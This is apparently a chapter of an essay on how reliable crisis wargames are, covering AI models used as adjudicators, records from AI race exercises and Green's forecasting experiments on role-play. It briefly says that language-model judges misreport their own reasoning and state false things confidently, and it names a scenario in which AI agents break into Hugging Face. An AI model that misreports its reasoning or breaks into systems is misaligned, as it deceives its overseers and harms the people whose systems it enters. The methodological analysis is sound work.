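An American working group chaired by Stephen Downes-Martin describes the opposite of a valid game as one that "appears valid and deceives the decision ..." (quoted in *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein's 2026 paper on AI systems as judges). In *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (2017), the group recommends that an independent board review everything from the objectives to the analysis. It would also let sponsors play the opponent, but not their own side or the adjudicator. If the health ministry paid for the hospital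 exercise, its officials could play the foreign government and look for weaknesses in the ministry's plan instead of defending it. The group also advises designers to keep a game as consistent as possible with the sponsor's preconceptions without letting these drive the design. That may make an unwelcome result easier to accept, but doing both is difficult.

### How much rulings change on a second attempt

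Two runs can end differently because of the players' choices, the dice rolls, the adjudicator's rulings or the organisers' changes to the scenario. In most series of games, several of these vary at once. Epstein isolated the adjudicator's effect by holding the other factors constant.

The test used a matrix-style exercise about an incident in July 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Seven roles, including the AI laboratory and a regulator, followed fixed scripts through nine games of six turns each, for a total of 378 actions. Each action came with the player's estimate of its odds, which an adjudicator turned into a target for a twenty-sided die. The rolls stayed the same throughout, so if an action succeeded under one ruling and failed under another, the adjudicator must have caused the difference.

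Two AI models, Anthropic's Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, served as adjudicators, and each judged the same actions twice. On the second attempt, 3 to 6% of outcomes changed when the models started from a rulebook's number and could adjust it, compared with 14 to 16% when they set the number themselves. Epstein expected a starting number to make the judgments more consistent, so the useful result is the size of the gap.

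The longer a harm chain is, the more likely it is that at least one ruling will differ between runs. If each ruling has a 5% chance of coming out differently, and the changes are independent, a chain of five rulings has a 23% chance of at least one difference. At 15% per ruling, the chance is 56%, so under free adjudication a second attempt at the same five-step route would differ in at least one step more often than not, even with the same judge, arguments and dice.

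Totals can hide these changes. Epstein also tried a panel of four AI judges, which reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes. The number of successes changed by only eight, because 24 reversals went one way and 16 the other. An analyst who compared only success rates would think the two methods nearly equivalent. In the hospital case, though, it matters a great deal whether the switch-off order succeeded and the minister's statement failed, or the reverse.

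One of the exercise's published findings rested on 15 rulings, and it appeared more or less often each time a judge repeated them. Epstein therefore asks organisers to publish the number of rulings behind each conclusion, which would take almost no effort. For example, the claim "Public trust collapsed in all three runs" is much less convincing once readers know that it rests on three rulings by the same facilitator.

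Mouat recommends recording how widely a group's estimates differ, because the spread is itself informative. In Epstein's test, the spread among the four AI judges did not predict which rulings were fragile. Human specialists from different fields might disagree in more informative ways, so Mouat's advice is still worth testing before anyone relies on it.

The experiment measured how much rulings varied, and Epstein stresses that it did not measure which rulings were right. Its players followed scripts, so they could not react to the judges' rulings. In a live game, a different ruling in the second turn would lead players to choose differently in the third, so the runs would probably differ more. Epstein belongs to the Long Game Project, which made the exercise, although the results are not very favorable to it.

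Organisers could run the same check with people. A second facilitator would read the written arguments, without seeing the original rulings, and rule on each action using the recorded dice rolls. If the two facilitators disagreed on one action in seven, the sponsor would have reason to be cautious about any conclusion that depends on a single ruling.

Whether language models should adjudicate depends partly on what they would replace. War on the Rocks argues that people should compare them with human play rather than with perfection. Human participants have quirks too, and averaging over many human games is expensive. A model can judge the same transcript fifty times and give a written reason each time. But models also state false things confidently, respond to small changes in wording, misreport their own reasoning and lose track of long games. Repeating the judgement cannot remove a bias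 that every copy of a model shares, whereas another human facilitator might have a different bias. Adding a second model helps only a little, since two models trained on similar text may share a mistake. In Epstein's test, switching models changed about three percentage points more outcomes than asking the same model again, but nine games are too few to confirm that difference. The sensible use of a model for now is as a second opinion on a human facilitator's rulings, with specialists checking the cases where the two differ.

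### The records behind the AI exercises

RAND and Intelligence Rising have left very different records. RAND has notes from every run of Robot Insurgency, and it published how many officials and analysts took part in each. If two groups raised different concerns, an analyst can at least compare their mix of participants. But RAND also made small changes to the scenario between runs, which could also explain the difference, and four runs are too few to tell which explanation is right.

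The findings from Intelligence Rising rest on three facilitators' memories of nearly four years of games. The structured questioning should have kept any one of them from steering the others, but interviews can't recover details that nobody wrote down, and people tend to remember dramatic games better than dull ones.

According to *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, the team developed an online version of its game in 2020 and returned to playing in person in 2022. Later players knew more about AI risk and portrayed their roles more confidently. If later games produced more agreements between governments, the cause could be better-informed players, the change of setting or the facilitators' growing experience.

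The findings are easier to judge after asking what produced each one. The facilitators report that several teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time. That result depends heavily on the technology tree, the starting supply of researchers and the dice, so it may reflect the rules more than the real world. They also report that technology companies tended to emphasise safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. The rules didn't require this, so it is reasonable evidence of how informed people behave when they play a company in a race, though real executives face employees, shareholders and courts that players don't.

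Theft of AI models and algorithmic secrets was among the most common events in the games. Players decided whether to attempt it, but the teams' cyber power and the facilitator's judgement determined whether it worked. The frequency of attempts is therefore better evidence than the frequency of successes.

The games are weak evidence that a race is likely to lead to direct military conflict, because every game starts from a competition between powerful states and companies. The facilitators write that running the games made them significantly more worried about such a conflict, which is understandable after watching dozens of confrontations.

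Some results may also depend on how well the players can act their roles. American participants found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. When an election changes the government halfway through a game, the new administration may therefore carry over much of the old one's policy.

These weaknesses matter less in an educational game. According to JAPCC, a NATO centre for air power, the players' experience is the intended result of such a game. Intelligence Rising aims both to explore possible futures and to raise awareness of AI risks. Participants can better understand why agreements are hard to keep even if the facilitator misjudged half the violations, but a government that wanted to know how often agreements fail would need a much better record.

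### Do role-players predict what real parties decide?

The closest thing to an experiment on formats comes from forecasting research. Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, compared three ways of predicting what the parties to a real conflict would decide. Some participants read about the conflict and used their judgement, game theorists applied their expertise, and other participants, mostly students, acted the conflict out.

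Everyone received much the same written material, with most of the conflicts disguised, and chose from the same list of possible decisions. Each role-player received one role and then met the others in character. In a dispute over nurses' pay, for example, two people played the managers, two played the union and one played a mediator. The parties had to accept the mediator if they failed to agree within half an hour. The role-players could improvise if they kept to their roles and the description. Most sessions took an hour or less, and the group's final decision counted as its forecast.

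Across six conflicts, the role-players matched the real decision 64% of the time, the game theorists 37% and the unaided judges 28%. Picking at random from the list of possible decisions would have been right 27% of the time.

Other researchers suggested that some types of conflict might suit game theorists better. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, responded by adding three conflicts of types that game theorists had tried to predict. Green also dropped one of the original six, which involved a drug company, because the consumers on the other side never took part. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for the resulting eight conflicts.

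| Conflict | Chance | Students' unaided judgement | Game theorists | Student role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists seeking government support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Manufacturer selling through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telephone company takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Investment in new steel plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| One employee's pay grievance | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
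| Iraq and Syria over the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

On the three new conflicts, the game theorists' accuracy averaged 39%, which was better than on the others, but the role-players averaged 63%. Few people would have expected the role-players to do better. Green asked 77 people with an interest in conflicts, including managers, academics and police educators, to estimate the accuracy of each method. Their median guesses were 50% for game theorists and 40% for role-players.

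Repeating the role-play also helped. A single role-play was wrong 38% of the time, but the most common decision across all role-plays of a conflict was right for seven of the eight conflicts. The exception was the artists' dispute, where most groups reached a compromise close to the real decision but only four of 14 matched it exactly. More runs would probably not have corrected this, because the groups tended to choose the wrong option.

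Green studied only eight conflicts and could not show that they were typical. The game theorists were volunteers, 21 of the 558 Green first approached plus two who joined later, and there is no evidence that they built formal models. Both facts weaken any conclusion about game theory, but they don't affect the comparison between role-play and unaided judgement, because students did both.

The fixed list of decisions is a more serious limitation for anyone designing a crisis exercise. The researchers drew up most of the lists after the conflicts had ended, and included an option they thought matched the real outcome. Even so, for three of the eight conflicts, most of the five people who later rated the options thought none fully matched the real decision. In an unfolding AI crisis, the decision that matters may be one that nobody has thought of. Because the lists were fixed, Green's experiments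 provide no evidence about whether role-play helps people find options that aren't listed.

The findings also lack independent confirmation. J. Scott Armstrong supplied much of the early data and worked with Green on later research. In his commentary, *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment*, Armstrong argues that the flaws in the 2002 design favoured game theory, so role-play's real advantage is probably larger. He may be right, but this is a collaborator's opinion. In 2005, Green could not find anyone else who had compared reasonable alternative methods in this way.

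The role-plays resembled short sessions of free play, but they needed no adjudicator because the forecast was whatever the parties decided between them. In the hospital case, the method suits predicting whether ministers would accuse the foreign state and how that state would respond, but it cannot predict how long the software repair will take. Role-play also lost its advantage in the drug company case, where there was no opponent to respond. The game theorists were right 84% of the time, and the role-players 76%.

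A seminar game in which everyone advises the same president has no opposing player, so participants predict China's reaction by reading and talking, much the same method Green's unaided judges used. Some of those judges discussed the conflict in pairs, and Green cites an earlier experiment in which giving judges the role descriptions did not improve their forecasts. Adding a China player would therefore probably improve a prediction of China's response more than another hour of discussion would. This is an inference, since only one of Green's conflicts was between states and none involved AI.

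Casting seems to have mattered less than organisers of senior exercises might expect. For the steel investment, Green put natural leaders and people good with numbers in the appropriate roles in eight groups. Five of these matched the real decision, compared with five of the other nine. In the nurses' dispute, two groups of experienced people, including negotiators, managers and mediators, talked for an hour and a half without agreeing, although both then correctly predicted the outcome. Too few groups took part to show that experience is useless, and an AI crisis exercise would still need specialists for the technical facts. But organisers who can't get real ministers could try several groups of ordinary participants before giving up on the question.

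A sponsor may also refuse to believe the result. In the late 1990s, Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, had its executives role-play rival generators in a new wholesale market. The executives ignored the behaviour they saw because it was so far from what they expected. A manager later told Green that the exercise had "already foretold the future", and the company suffered for ignoring it.

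### Using the formats in sequence

No single format can find a new route, test each step of it and measure how different groups respond. War on the Rocks uses a stylised story about a famous wargame designer to show the danger of relying on one event. The designer holds one big game in which the American side lacks the forces to fight effectively, then reports that the country needs a much larger force. This conclusion becomes the accepted view of the region, and Congress asks the designer for a briefing. A series of smaller games and studies would have given people several chances to check the conclusion.

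For an AI crisis, the sponsor can choose each format according to the question it has to answer.

| Question | Format | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| What might happen that the designers have missed? | Free play | Each new route, and which rulings it depended on |
| What would officials need to know? | Seminar game | Unanswered questions and disagreements |
| Which steps of a route are doubtful? | Matrix game with probability cards | The spread of estimates and the reasons for them |
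| Does one change in events alter what groups decide? | Scripted replay | How many groups chose each option |

Suppose free play has produced the route in which patients cross the border and the ministers drop their accusation. The organisers invite ambulance managers, hospital staff, lawyers and former officials to a matrix game about its steps. Nearly everyone holds up a card giving the ambulance step a probability of 70% or more. The cards are split on whether foreign hospitals can read the patients' records, but this is a question of fact, so the organisers telephone somebody who knows. The cards are also split on whether the ministers would drop the accusation, with several people at 10% and several at 90%. Nobody can look that up, so this is the step to examine further.

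For the replay, the organisers recruit twenty groups to play the cabinet. All receive the same briefing and sabotage rumour. Ten groups, chosen at random, also learn that the foreign state has taken 300 patients. Each group then decides whether to accuse that state.

Suppose eight of the ten groups without the transfer make the accusation, compared with three of the ten with it. If the transfer made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear about 7% of the time, so the result is fairly good but not conclusive evidence that the transfer restrains ministers. With only four groups, two in each condition, the same method would be nearly useless, because if two groups made the accusation, they would both be in the same condition by chance one time in three.

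Replaying an exercise with twenty groups can be affordable. Green estimated that writing a description of a conflict takes about a week, and that each student role-play then costs about as much as an hour of an expert's time. At that rate, twenty replays would cost about as much as 60 hours of expert work, including the week of writing. Senior officials would cost far more, so organisers could run most of the replays with students or junior staff and a few with officials to check whether they respond differently.

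The replay would still show only how people playing the cabinet respond once the patients are abroad. Testing whether the foreign state would accept them would require other groups to play its government.

Mistakes can also pass from one stage to the next. If the free-play adjudicator wrongly assumed that surgical patients could survive the journey, all twenty cabinets would be responding to an impossible event. The organisers should check the facts behind a route before they build a replay on it, and list the assumptions they couldn't check.

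Organisers should sometimes return to free play because of what happens in a replay. For example, a few of the cabinets might refuse to accuse the foreign state for fear that it would treat the patients as hostages. If nobody had thought of this before, the possibility deserves its own session, in which someone plays the foreign government and can decide whether to send the patients home.
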